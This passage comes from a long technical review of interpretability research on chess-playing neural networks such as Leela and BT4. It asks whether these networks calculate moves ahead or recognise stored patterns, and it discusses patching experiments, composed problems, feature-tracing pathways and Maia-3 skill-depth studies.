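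Cruz's analysis of L12H12 in these puzzles suggests that Leela processes the lines separately. The head carries information from each line's 3rd move to the same line's 1st, with little sign of information crossing between lines. This doesn't rule out search, since a conventional chess program can also score each line separately and then pick the highest. Patching the squares doesn't show whether Leela's scores reflect where each line leads, or only how closely the position resembles others in which such a move worked.

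The results were different in positions with two checkmates. Cruz found no Lichess puzzle of type 112 in which Leela's two top first moves both forced mate on the 3rd move, and so made such positions by hand. In these, L12H12 linked each mating square to its own first move, but also to the first move of the other line. This could be a sign that Leela compares the two lines, or it could mean that the head matches any promising mating square with any promising first move, whether or not they belong to the same line. Such positions may never have come up in Leela's training, and Leela doesn't always play either mate in them.

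Cruz also found 10 puzzles in which the first two moves are the same but two different third moves give mate. In the puzzle where L12H12 had the most influence, both mating squares supported the same first move. A second mate doesn't help a search program that has reliably found one mate, because one is enough to win. It would strengthen the case for the first move in a network that adds up evidence, and it might also do so in a search program that can misjudge either mate.

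Jenner described a related test in the interview with Filan. In a few puzzles with two first moves that each lead to checkmate, the researchers interfered with one or both moves and measured how Leela's evaluation of the position changed. The evaluation stayed high when they interfered with one move, but when they interfered with both, Leela no longer predicted a win, and the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Jenner thought this looked like a logical "or", or like taking the maximum over the two lines. That would be closer to search than anything in the patching results for moves, because the evaluation isn't divided among competing moves the way probability is.

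Simply adding the contributions of the two mates can produce much the same pattern when the evaluation is measured as a probability. Suppose that the log odds of winning are −2 without either mate and that each mate adds 4. With both mates, the probability of winning is 99.8%. Removing one lowers it only to 88%, while removing both lowers it to 12%. Jenner's group tried the test only briefly and never published it because they saw no easy way to find many such puzzles automatically.

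The published evidence for two lines is also limited. The four groups that Cruz reports contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, a total of 267 of the 609. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela's two probabilities differ noticeably, which may help explain why the effects are smaller than in the one-line experiments. The results are averages, so they don't show in how many puzzles the second line matters. Cruz also chose positions where Leela is undecided, so the results don't show whether it considers an alternative when it is confident of its move.

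Cruz concedes that the experiments, on both the longer lines and the pairs, can't determine whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. This cautious conclusion fits the results better than the abstract's claim that Leela considers several sequences "rather than focusing on a single line of play". For future work, Cruz suggests testing Leela on positions unlike those in the training data, or on chess with slightly different rules, where stored patterns should be less reliable.

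## Whether the evidence shows search or pattern recognition

A strong player sees a knight sacrifice on g6 at a glance because the pattern is familiar, and only then checks the details. Leela may likewise have learned to recognize many combinations, each a few moves long. It could then pick the right first move in a puzzle without working out the moves that follow.

### How a stored pattern could produce the same results

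When Jenner presented the team's results on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a network with "multi-move patterns" would produce all of them. In the running example, the network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. At that stage it sometimes sacrifices the knight for nothing. With more training, it learns that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

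T82 could do this in one pass without simulating a move. The early layers would work out which squares each piece can reach. The vector for h4 would then collect three conditions: a white rook can reach the square, no black piece guards it, and nothing can block the file. If all three held, the network would mark h4 as a mating square. An attention head would copy the mark to g6, where the rest of the pattern is in place, and the score of the knight move would rise. The network would never represent the board after the pawn takes the knight.

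Interfering with h4 would disrupt this network's choice of move just as it disrupts Leela's, and a probe could find the marked square. The critic concluded that such methods can't distinguish the two accounts even in principle. Any network that solves these puzzles must have the information about h4, and the dispute is over how the network obtains it.

Jenner replied that the two accounts are ends of a continuous range. A network could learn the pattern only for these exact squares, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It could also learn something more general, such as that the pawn on h7 is effectively pinned and so doesn't really protect g6, which would also cover captures on g6 by other pieces. The critic answered that general components are not enough. Suppose that in training no piece had ever blocked this checkmate. A network that recognizes patterns might compute that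 the bishop can reach h6 and still play the sacrifice, because nothing connects that fact to the sacrifice. A network that looks ahead would follow the rook move, find the bishop's reply and reject the line.

Part of this disagreement is about what "look-ahead" means. If it means using a representation of later moves to choose the current one, a pattern that includes "rook to h4" as a component arguably qualifies. The critic also requires a procedure that works on combinations unlike any in the training data.

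Neither side has gone through the findings one by one, so this comparison is interpretation. Stored patterns easily explain why the squares of the opponent's reply matter so little, since a network using a stored pattern need not work out the capture on g6. They also explain why different attention heads matter for lines of different shapes, and why interfering with one of two candidate lines helps the other, as Cruz found.

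The importance of a single head, L12H12, is harder to explain as pattern recognition. It links the later square to the earlier one in puzzles with different pieces on different parts of the board. If Leela had learned each pattern separately, the links would probably be spread over many heads. Jenner cites the attention heads, rather than the probe, as his best evidence for a shared mechanism. Someone who favors pattern recognition could reply that the patterns share components, but this explanation becomes more like Jenner's as the number of shared components grows.

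Longer lines are also a problem for the pattern account. The critic points out that possible combinations multiply so fast that almost every deep one is new. Yet the square of the 5th move matters in most of the groups that Cruz tested, and the square of the 7th has a slight effect. Leela might chain short patterns together, with the result of one serving as a condition for the next, but that would already be a simple form of look-ahead.

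### The test with composed problems

In September 2024 the critic published an experiment on LessWrong that uses the evaluations from Leela's value head. If Leela picks the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, its evaluation should show that it is winning. If it picks the move because the position fits a familiar pattern, the evaluation may stay low.

The positions came from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers design problems to be hard to guess, and the positions differ from those in ordinary games. Of 193,704 problems, 54,424 remained after the critic removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish. In many of these White wins easily anyway and the difficulty is to win quickly, which Leela never trained to do. The critic therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move,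 of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten. (Mate in $n$ counts only the winner's moves, so a mate in 2 takes three moves in the sense used for Leela.)

Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved deeper mates more often, although these are usually harder for a person or a search program. Its estimated probability of winning averaged about 40% at every depth in the mates it solved and about 30% in those it missed. The critic suspected that even this gap came from differences between the problems. The estimate depended heavily on material, and its average fell to zero when White was far enough behind, even in problems where Leela had picked the winning move.

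The critic conceded that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, but held that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of its strength.

The result for depth is the weakest part of the critic's case. The critic attributes it to shorter mates having more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer moves in which to be ingenious. That would make shorter mates harder even for a network that looks ahead. Many of the deeper mates are also longer than seven moves, which Cruz found to be about Leela's limit.

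The flat evaluations are stronger evidence, because some are of positions with a mate in 2, which is well within that limit. The value head learns from the final result of each game, which is a noisier signal than the one the policy head learns from. But the two heads share the same layers, so if those layers detected forced mates, the value head should have learned to use that information.

Composed problems may also test for something Jenner and colleagues never claimed. A typical mate in 2 begins with a quiet move, and each of Black's many replies allows a different mate. Solving it by calculation requires comparing many branches, whereas the look-ahead experiments used positions with one forced line. The critic did say the test was for search, and the results are better evidence against search than against look-ahead along a single line.

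### Jenner's reply

Jenner guessed the problems were so hard that Leela often found the first move partly by luck, because the move looked natural. He had used a weaker network to filter his own puzzles so that a correct first move would be evidence that Leela had found the tactic.

He predicted from this that patching and ablation would have smaller effects on the composed problems. He also expected the weak network to give the right first move a fair probability. He expected Leela to be less confident than on his puzzles, and to get later moves wrong fairly often even after finding the first. These predictions are easy to check, but neither he nor the critic reported checking them. The critic had considered filtering the problems with a weaker model but decided against it, because selecting problems that transformers find hard would draw complaints that the test was rigged.

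Jenner and the critic agree on more than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. The critic argued that there must be a point between pattern recognition and search after which a network can discard stored knowledge because a general procedure replaces it, and that Leela has not reached it. Jenner said he would probably also put Leela below such a point, since he expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

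However, he declined to classify Leela as doing either search or pattern recognition. He describes a range from a table that lists a move for every position to a brute-force search with no heuristics, and considers Leela far from both. He sets no point on this range where pattern recognition becomes search, because a network needs less stored knowledge as soon as it moves away from the table. He claims only that Leela's computation has a particular structure, in which information about later moves feeds into the choice of the current one. The composed problems don't contradict that claim, but they make it hard to believe that Leela reliably calculates forced wins.

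### Strong play without a search program

Before the project, Jenner was fairly convinced that any network as strong as Leela had to be doing something like search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known example of such strength in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take about 24 years if done one after another. They then trained transformers to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move.

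The largest model has 16 layers and 270 million parameters. It evaluates each legal move separately and plays the one it rates highest. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, and Stockfish, given the same time per move as in the training data, solved 99.8%.

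Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the model can't have memorized the answers. Ruoss and colleagues infer that a transformer can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation, and that large transformers are more than statistical pattern recognizers. The first inference is sound if it concerns the results of the search, but it doesn't follow that the model goes through similar steps. Ruling out memorized positions also doesn't refute the critic's account, since a multi-move pattern can apply to positions that weren't in the training data.

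The model's failures don't settle the question either. It sometimes wavers between two winning plans, because the training data gave every forced mate the same value of 100%. It can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which is a draw, because it doesn't see the earlier moves. Both problems come from how the researchers set up the training. Strong players who reviewed its games found that a single tactical blunder explained most of its losses to other programs. Either a missing exception to a pattern or look-ahead that stops too early would cause such blunders.

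Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a smaller model while keeping its parameter count fixed, reasoning that more layers would allow more steps of calculation. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. A commenter on Jenner's post took the plateau from 8 layers onward as a sign that such networks learn only shallow look-ahead. It could equally mean that recognizing patterns takes about eight layers. The drop from 2 layers to 4 also suggests that some of the differences reflect how well each training run went.

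Leela's developers responded with *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), which compared their networks with DeepMind's model on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. It took the DeepMind model's scores from a chart in the paper by Ruoss and colleagues. The newest Leela networks did clearly better when they chose moves by evaluation. BT4 did better even when it played its policy's top move, although choosing by evaluation usually adds about 150 rating points.

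Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, give figures for a related family of networks, which they trained on games that an earlier Leela-type network had played with search:

| Network | Runs per move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, 6M parameters | One | 2105 | 65.3% |
| DeepMind transformer, 9M | One per legal move | 2007 | 85.5% |
| Chessformer, 240M | One | 2347 | 93.5% |
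| Chessformer, 240M | One per legal move | 2385 | 97.6% |
| DeepMind transformer, 270M | One per legal move | 2299 | 93.5% |

The larger Chessformer, run once per move, matches the 270M model with about a thirtieth of the computation. The small Chessformer is rated about 100 points higher than the small DeepMind model but solves 20 percentage points fewer puzzles, so a network can play better overall while being much worse at tactics. One likely reason for the puzzle gap is that the DeepMind model runs once for every legal move, which Monroe and Chalmers liken to a search one move deep.

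Good judgment can also outperform calculation. In one game, Leela held a draw by building a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. The large Chessformer gives the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and predicts a draw as the most likely result. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated its own side as winning easily. Jenner similarly attributed Leela's strength largely to very good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. He had the impression that the look-ahead mechanisms are much less common in such positions, so even a rating far above 2600 would be weak evidence that Leela looks ahead.

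### Tests that would separate the two accounts

The critic proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced mate, with one type of combination removed from the mate examples but kept in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could follow the moves it has learned and recognize the mate at the end, while one that relies on patterns would never have learned that this combination leads to mate. Jenner expected a network to pass this test for a narrow type of combination simply because the two outputs share most of their computation. He was less sure about a broad type, such as all back-rank mates. That would make the broad version the better test, but nobody appears to have run it.

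In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a model on kinds of positions it had not seen in training. They trained a copy of the 270M design to output Stockfish's preferred move, after removing from the training data every position where a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, or two bishops on squares of the same color. On puzzles with such pieces, the model still found the whole solution 54.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% on ordinary puzzles. This is evidence against the model relying on patterns that depend on the exact set of pieces. But an extra queen may have nothing to do with the winning line, and an ordinary pattern would then be enough to solve the puzzle.

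The model did far worse on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 rooks against a lone king. Its moves were legal 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. With so many pieces, many moves probably win equally fast, so the 2% figure overstates the failure. Still, only 13.8% of the model's moves were among Stockfish's top ten, and a network that could follow even short lines should have done better.

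Tests on Chess960, in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order, have given mixed results. The 9M model of Ruoss and colleagues fell from a rating of 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960. The model that Mészáros and colleagues trained had about the same Lichess rating in both games (1550 and 1571), but in tournaments against weak settings of Stockfish it dropped from third to fifth of six. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings and so get weaker along with the model, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

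In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The model made legal moves 96% of the time but finished last. Neither Horde nor Chess960 tests look-ahead alone, because Chess960 also prevents a network from relying on opening knowledge, and a network could look ahead well in Horde but still misjudge the positions it reached.

A cleaner test would change how one piece moves and then train Leela briefly on the new game. If Leela works out consequences from how the pieces move, it should need to relearn only the changed move, and it should soon find combinations it had not seen under the new rule. If it has stored the combinations, it would have to relearn them one by one. The critic suggested a similar test with helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, but expected the results to be hard to interpret. Jenner thought Leela would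 learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, mostly through something closer to pattern recognition. Nobody seems to have tried altered rules on Leela while examining its activations.

If problems became harder for Leela with depth alone, that would be good evidence of calculation, but the effect of depth is hard to isolate because longer combinations also tend to be rarer and more complex. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) ran into this problem when it compared familiar with unfamiliar positions, and describes some confounding of the two as unavoidable. One could reduce the confounding by adding forced moves to the start of a combination that Leela solves, which would put the same final pattern two or four moves further away. The composed problems varied in depth but not in this controlled way, and Cruz measured how clearly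 Leela represents later moves rather than how often it finds the first.

More patching of the same kind is unlikely to help. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examined how the 270M model of Ruoss and colleagues represents pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its king. Changing the activations along a direction found by a probe altered the model's evaluations, but control experiments, including one that used the direction of a broader concept, cast doubt on what the change meant. It would be more convincing to trace the steps by which Leela gets from the board to its move, as researchers have done for a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

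## Tracing how Leela arrives at a move, feature by feature

The patching and ablation experiments on Leela can show that information about a later move is stored at that move's target square, but not how the network computed it. In a preprint of April 2026, Lin and colleagues try to trace the whole computation from the board to the move. They use BT4, which has 15 layers, like T82, but 32 attention heads per layer instead of 24. It represents each square with a vector of 1,024 numbers. They express each layer's computation as a sum of interpretable features, remove these features one at a time to find which ones matter for a given move, and connect those in a graph they call a reasoning pathway.

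### Rewriting each layer as a sum of features

For each feed-forward step, Lin and colleagues train a transcoder that takes the same input vector $x$ and learns to predict the step's output $y$:

$$z=\text{TopK}(W_E\,x+b_E),\qquad \hat y=W_D\,z+b_D$$

The first formula gives each of 16,384 features a score, keeps the 30 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second multiplies each of those 30 features' directions by the feature's score and adds up the results.

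Attention is harder to rewrite as simpler units because the information each square receives depends on the other squares. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a method for doing this in language models. They argue that one attention head often does several unrelated jobs, and that several heads can share a job. About a quarter of the units they extracted drew on more than one of the original heads.

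Their low-rank sparse attention replaces a layer's few heads with thousands of much simpler ones. Each simple head computes attention weights in the usual way, but it takes only one number from each sending square and writes its result along only one direction. Its activation on square $i$ is

$$z_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,(w\cdot x_j)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that square $i$ gives to square $j$, $x_j$ is the vector for square $j$, and $w$ is what the head reads. The sum has one term for each sending square, so researchers can tell exactly how much each square contributed. In a language model doing the sum 36 + 62, He and colleagues found one such head for a first number between 27 and 43, one for a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and one for a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three.

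Lin and colleagues also call these heads features. They again use 16,384 per layer and keep the 30 most active on each square, so a position has up to 57,600 active features (30 on each of 64 squares, in two modules in each of 15 layers).

The features only approximate the real layers. They explain more than 60% of the variation in every module's output, but the share is lowest for attention in the middle layers, which is also where the squares of later moves start to matter in T82. Lin and colleagues don't report whether BT4 would still choose the same moves if the features replaced the real layers. In their experiments, they keep the real layers running and only add or subtract the direction of a chosen feature. Errors therefore don't build up from layer to layer, but the trace omits whatever the features fail to capture.

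### Checking the features against written rules

Once the researchers have a guess about a feature's meaning, they write it down as a rule and test it by program on up to 1,000 of the feature's activations. They report precision (how many of the activations fit the rule) and recall (how many fitting squares activate the feature). Five of the results show how much they vary:

| Proposed meaning | Layer (0–14) | Precision | Recall |
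|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight stands here | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's pawns can capture the piece here | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| One of the player's bishops can reach this square | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| The enemy queen threatens to give checkmate here | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The network's top move starts here | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The feature for the enemy queen's mating threat is inactive on 90% of the squares where that threat exists, and a third of its activations occur where there is no such threat. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to feature splitting, in which several features each cover a narrower set of cases than the rule does. They add that their test counts some fairly weak activations as errors, because it treats a feature as active once it reaches 10% of its maximum. Both explanations are reasonable, but they also mean that a tactical feature's name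 only roughly describes what activates it.

They publish such results for 21 features, which they selected from nearly half a million. As a broader check, three chess players, the strongest rated above 2100, scored how consistent features' activations looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for ordinary neurons. The players rated the attention features without seeing which squares had contributed, which probably lowered the attention score. Language models couldn't label features reliably, even when the researchers gave them the position and the active squares.

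### From features to a pathway

To build the pathway for one move, the researchers run the network on a position and change the residual stream at one layer:

$$\tilde h = h+\alpha\,a\,w$$

Here $a$ is a feature's activation, $w$ is its direction and $\alpha$ is a chosen factor. Setting $\alpha=-1$ removes the feature's contribution, and the rest of the computation runs as normal. The resulting change in the move's probability is the feature's effect on that move. In the case study they keep the 200 features with the largest effects, remove each in turn and measure how much every later feature on the list changes. They draw an arrow between two features if the change exceeds 10%. Finally, they group features with similar meanings so that people can read the graph.

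The arrows therefore come from interventions rather than correlations. Lin and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ between −2 and 2 for ten random features in each of 100 positions, and found that the effect on the top move was close to proportional to $\alpha$ (an average correlation of 0.96, ignoring the sign). This supports treating a feature's effect as linear when it is changed alone. It doesn't show that the effects of several features add up, and removing one feature can have little effect if others carry the same information.

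### A checkmate that BT4 ranks second

The main case study is a position where White can give checkmate in one move. The white queen on h3 takes the pawn on h7, and the king can't recapture because a white bishop on d3 guards the square. A black rook on f7 would defend h7, but Black's own knight on g7 is in the way. BT4 gives the checkmating move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for taking the knight with a pawn and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

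BT4 rarely makes this kind of mistake. Lin and colleagues report that it solves 99.6% of Lichess mate-in-one puzzles. The case study can show how the network goes wrong in one unusual position, but it may not be typical of how BT4 handles mates.

Lin and colleagues first looked for features that track the bishop. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information from d3 to h7, and all three respond to squares that a bishop can reach. Cutting this connection in all three lowered the probability of the mate only from 28.8% to 23.4%, while subtracting each feature at twice its strength lowered it to 0.7%. They conclude that the network stores the bishop's control of h7 redundantly in different layers. The small effect of cutting the connection fits this explanation. The drop to 0.7% is harder to interpret, because subtracting a feature at twice its strength removes it and also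 pushes the network in the opposite direction.

Another attention feature, in layer 0, marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. In this position it is active on g7 and correctly inactive on h7, because the knight blocks the rook. The researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, so that the network represented the h7 pawn as defended. The network's probability for the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. The copy also switched off a later feature for squares the queen can attack, and weakened by 31.5% a feature for squares where the queen can give mate. This is the clearest result in the case study, because the edit has a definite meaning in chess and the network responds as a player would if the pawn were defended. The result is slightly weakened because Lin and colleagues report no control in which they copied an unrelated feature onto h7, and because the rule they print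 for the rook feature refers to an enemy knight, which is probably a slip.

The last experiment concerns White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate. When the researchers took it off the board, BT4 chose the mate. Removing the layer-0 feature that detects the player's own pawns, on that one square, had nearly the same effect:

| Move | Unchanged | Pawn feature on g2 removed | Pawn taken off the board |
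|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% (logit 2.04) | 90.6% (3.53) | 91.7% (3.59) |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% (2.26) | 1.2% (−0.79) | 0.3% (−2.29) |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% (1.95) | 0.3% (−2.24) | 0.6% (−1.42) |

The last two columns match closely, which is good evidence that BT4 represents the pawn with this feature. Why the pawn matters is harder to explain. Lin and colleagues propose that the pawn makes White's position look secure because it protects the queen on h3 and shields the king, and that the network therefore chooses a cautious move. Sandmann and colleagues found a related preference for caution in the late layers of T82.

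Judging by the logits, this explanation seems incomplete. Removing the feature raised the mate's logit by 1.49, which would have raised its probability to about 64% if the other logits had not changed. The rest of the increase came from a sharp fall in the logits of the two rival moves. The probability of capturing on d7 with the queen fell to almost zero, even though part of the proposed explanation is that BT4 now represents the queen as unprotected and so favors moving it.

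Lin and colleagues tested two of the steps in between, and both had small effects. Removing the pawn feature had weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. Suppressing that later feature directly, at twice its strength, raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 for removing the pawn feature. They also copied a feature for rook and queen threats from g2 to g7, which lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%, far short of the fall to 1.2%. Most of the pawn's influence must therefore pass through features they didn't single out, or through many features acting together.

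### Whether different moves use different features

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of BT4's two most likely moves across many positions. For each move they took the 100 features with the largest effects. They then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either:

$$O=\frac{|V_1\cap V_2|}{|V_1\cup V_2|}$$

If two lists of 100 have $k$ features in common, the overlap is $k/(200-k)$, so the percentages convert roughly into numbers of shared features:

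| Positions | Overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | About 13 |
| Top move ahead by at least 80 points | 1.63% | About 3 |
| Top two within 20 points | 8.39% | About 15 |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% | About 24 |
| Two random lists of features | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

They interpret this as parallel reasoning, in which the network uses a separate set of features to work on each candidate move. A related measure supports this interpretation. When BT4 is confident, removing a feature changes later features on the same move's pathway by 67.1% on average, but those on the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

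Some of this separation follows from the design of the output head, which scores a move from the final vectors of its two squares. After squares exchange information for the last time, a feature on any other square can't affect that score. From then on, two moves that share no square must depend on different parts of the board, even in an untrained network. Lin and colleagues found that the share of a move's important features on its own two squares rises from layer to layer and is close to 100% by the last layer, which they say fits the head's design. Given this design, moves that start on the same square should also overlap more than others, and they overlap about twice as much.

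The head doesn't force this separation in the early and middle layers, because information can still travel from any square to any other. Any separation there would have to be learned, but the published overlaps combine all the layers, so they don't show how much there is in these layers alone. It is also unclear whether one feature active on two squares counts once or twice. For example, the network might use the same feature, "a rook can reach this square", to assess two rook moves to different squares. If the two activations count separately, the pathways will seem to have nothing in common even though the network assesses both moves the same way.

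The use of probabilities creates another difficulty, particularly for the very low overlap in confident positions. Let A and B be the top two moves, and suppose that removing a feature lowers both their logits by a small amount $\delta$. The probability of B then falls by about

$$\delta\,p_B\,(1-p_A-p_B)$$

If the feature had supported only B, B's probability would have fallen by $\delta\,p_B(1-p_B)$. With A at 90% and B at 5%, the shared feature's effect on B is a nineteenth of the effect of a feature that supports only B, so it would probably not appear on B's list. With the case study's probabilities of 36% and 29%, it is about half. Features that support both moves are therefore much harder to detect when the network is confident, which could partly explain the drop from 8.39% to 1.63%. Ranking features by their effect on a move's logit would avoid this problem. To measure the influence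 of the output head, researchers could repeat the comparison on a network whose head reads the whole board at once.

The low overlap is consistent with Cruz's finding that L12H12 mostly keeps two candidate lines apart, but neither result shows that the network compares them.

### Look-ahead in the traced positions

The appendix includes the running example, the knight sacrifice on g6. One feature on the pathway for the knight move represents that Black's pawn on h7 covers g6. A group of rook-attack features is active on h4, where the rook will give mate two moves later. Attention features, including one in the last layer, then carry information from h4 to g6.

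Jenner and colleagues found that L12H12 does the same in T82. Lin and colleagues studied a different network, BT4, and chose neither the squares nor the heads in advance, so their result is a useful confirmation. But it covers only one position, and they give no figure for how much the knight move depends on the features on h4.

The rook features could help distinguish look-ahead from stored patterns, but first we would need to know what activates them. Another BT4 feature, in layer 8, marks with 98.3% precision the squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. A program can apply that rule to the current board without working out any replies, yet the feature represents a threat that becomes real only once the line is open. If the features on h4 work the same way, they would be part of a stored pattern. An informative test would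 be to add the black pawn on h6 that spoils the mate in the patching experiments and check whether the rook features on h4 switch off.

The other traced positions are more open to interpretation. In one, Black's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 brings a knight to defend. An attention feature in layer 13 marks h7 as a square the knight could defend, and one in layer 14 carries this information to the knight's destination. In another, BT4 gives a check on c4 that also stops a mate threatened by the enemy queen, and features for both the attack and the threat lie on the pathway. The hardest example is a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. BT4 ranks it first with 42.7%, while the strongest of the three players might well have missed it. The features seem to represent that the move opens a file for a rook and allows a later queen check, but none represents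 how the knights work together on c3, which is also part of the idea.

This evidence comes from five positions worked through in detail on one network. The people who named the features also knew the solutions, so they could have mistaken features that respond to something simpler for parts of a plan. Longer lines would be worth tracing because BT4's success rate on puzzles falls from 97.0% on mates in two to 89.0% on mates in three, 77.6% on mates in four and 70.7% on mates in five. Comparing the pathways for long mates that BT4 finds with the pathways for those it misses might show where the computation goes wrong.

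### Features in other chess networks

An earlier attempt to find planning features in Leela had less success. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, studied older, convolutional versions of the network. As Schut and colleagues had done with AlphaZero, he contrasted positions from a preferred line of play with positions from worse ones, but trained a sparse autoencoder on the contrast instead of searching for one concept at a time.

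The autoencoder receives the activations for the starting position together with those for a position further along one of the lines. It divides its 2,048 features into a common set $c$ and a differentiating set $d$. Training adds a penalty

$$\lVert c^+-c^-\rVert_1+\lVert d^+\odot d^-\rVert_1$$

where the plus and minus signs stand for the better and the worse line, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of features entry by entry. The first term pushes the common features to take the same values on both lines. The second penalizes any differentiating feature that is active on both.

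A linear classifier using the differentiating features reached an F1 score of only 0.566 at telling better lines from worse ones, a task these features were meant to make easy. The common features, which should have been of no use, scored 0.537. Poupart shows a feature that seems to concern the safety of pieces and another for rook threats, but says that he cherry-picked the examples. Some features simply marked one square, such as a1, and others were active only for a single line, as if the autoencoder had memorized it. Even good features wouldn't have shown planning within one forward pass, because the network was given the later positions as input.

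Monroe and colleagues offer a fairer sample of what a transcoder finds. They trained one on the feed-forward steps in the fourth and fifth of the eight layers of an earlier Maia-3 checkpoint, and it reproduced the outputs with an error of 1.6%. They tried to describe the first 20 features of each layer, whose order is arbitrary, rather than choosing their best examples. Of the 38 features they describe, they mark six as not interpretable and one as only partly interpretable.

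Many of the other features are quite specific. One marks an enemy knight that the player's bishop attacks and an enemy bishop defends, and another marks squares where the player's knight can give check. A feature in the fifth layer is active on squares that an enemy pawn controls or will soon control. The accuracy of these descriptions is unknown because they come from looking at the squares where each feature is most active, without the written rules that Lin and colleagues used.

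### Skill and depth in Maia-3

Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as part of its input, so researchers can make the same network predict the moves of weaker or stronger players. In September 2026, Litman used this to investigate where in the network the computation happens as the skill setting rises. He studied forks of the king and queen in the 23-million-parameter version, which has 8 layers with 16 attention heads each.

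Litman collected 500 forks each by pawns, knights, bishops and rooks from human games. For each fork he removed every one of the 128 heads in turn and recorded how much the logit of the forking move changed, and he repeated this at 19 skill settings from 700 to 2500. If $m_\ell$ is the sum of these changes for the heads in layer $\ell$, ignoring their signs, the average depth of the work is

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

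For knight forks, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest and the highest setting, compared with 0.52 layers for pawns and rooks and 0.55 for bishops. The average increased at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces, and more than half of the knight's shift came between the 700 and 1100 settings. These figures include only positions where the fork was the network's top move at every setting.

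Litman tested whether the depth simply rises with the network's confidence in the move, using blunders that leave a piece undefended. The network finds these blunders less likely as the skill setting rises, but their average depth still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Some of the shift is therefore general, and knight forks add to it. In the same set of positions, the shift was 0.86 layers for the full fork, 0.40 when the move only gave check, and 0.34 when the enemy king was moved out of the fork.

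The early layers still contribute, and removing one head in the third layer changes the logit by roughly the same amount at every setting. As the setting rises, one head in the sixth layer and one in the eighth become four to eight times as important for knight forks. At the highest setting, these two heads account for 30% of the total effect. The sixth-layer head appears to link a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could attack both it and another piece. An earlier post on Maia-3, *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, also found that the fork's logit settles after the attention step of block 5, though its evidence was only correlational.

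Removing heads one at a time can underestimate the role of early layers if several heads there do the same job. Litman therefore also used the logit lens, and found that the fork's logit reaches 75% of its final value later when the skill setting is higher. He mainly studied one size of network, but first results for the smaller and larger versions look similar.

He compares the shift with a finding that stronger human players plan further ahead, but using later layers doesn't necessarily mean looking more moves ahead. On Lichess puzzles, the shift exceeded that of the best alternative move by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. If the network used deeper layers at higher skill settings mainly to calculate longer lines, the shift should have been largest for the longer mates.

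## Winning moves that Leela finds and does not play

BT4 ranked a mate in one as its second choice, then ranked it first when Lin and colleagues removed a pawn from g2. A network can apparently have much of what it needs to find the right move and still choose another. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports something similar for T82. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output doesn't. The August 2025 version of the paper describes how the ranking changes from layer to layer but does not explain why Leela drops the right move.

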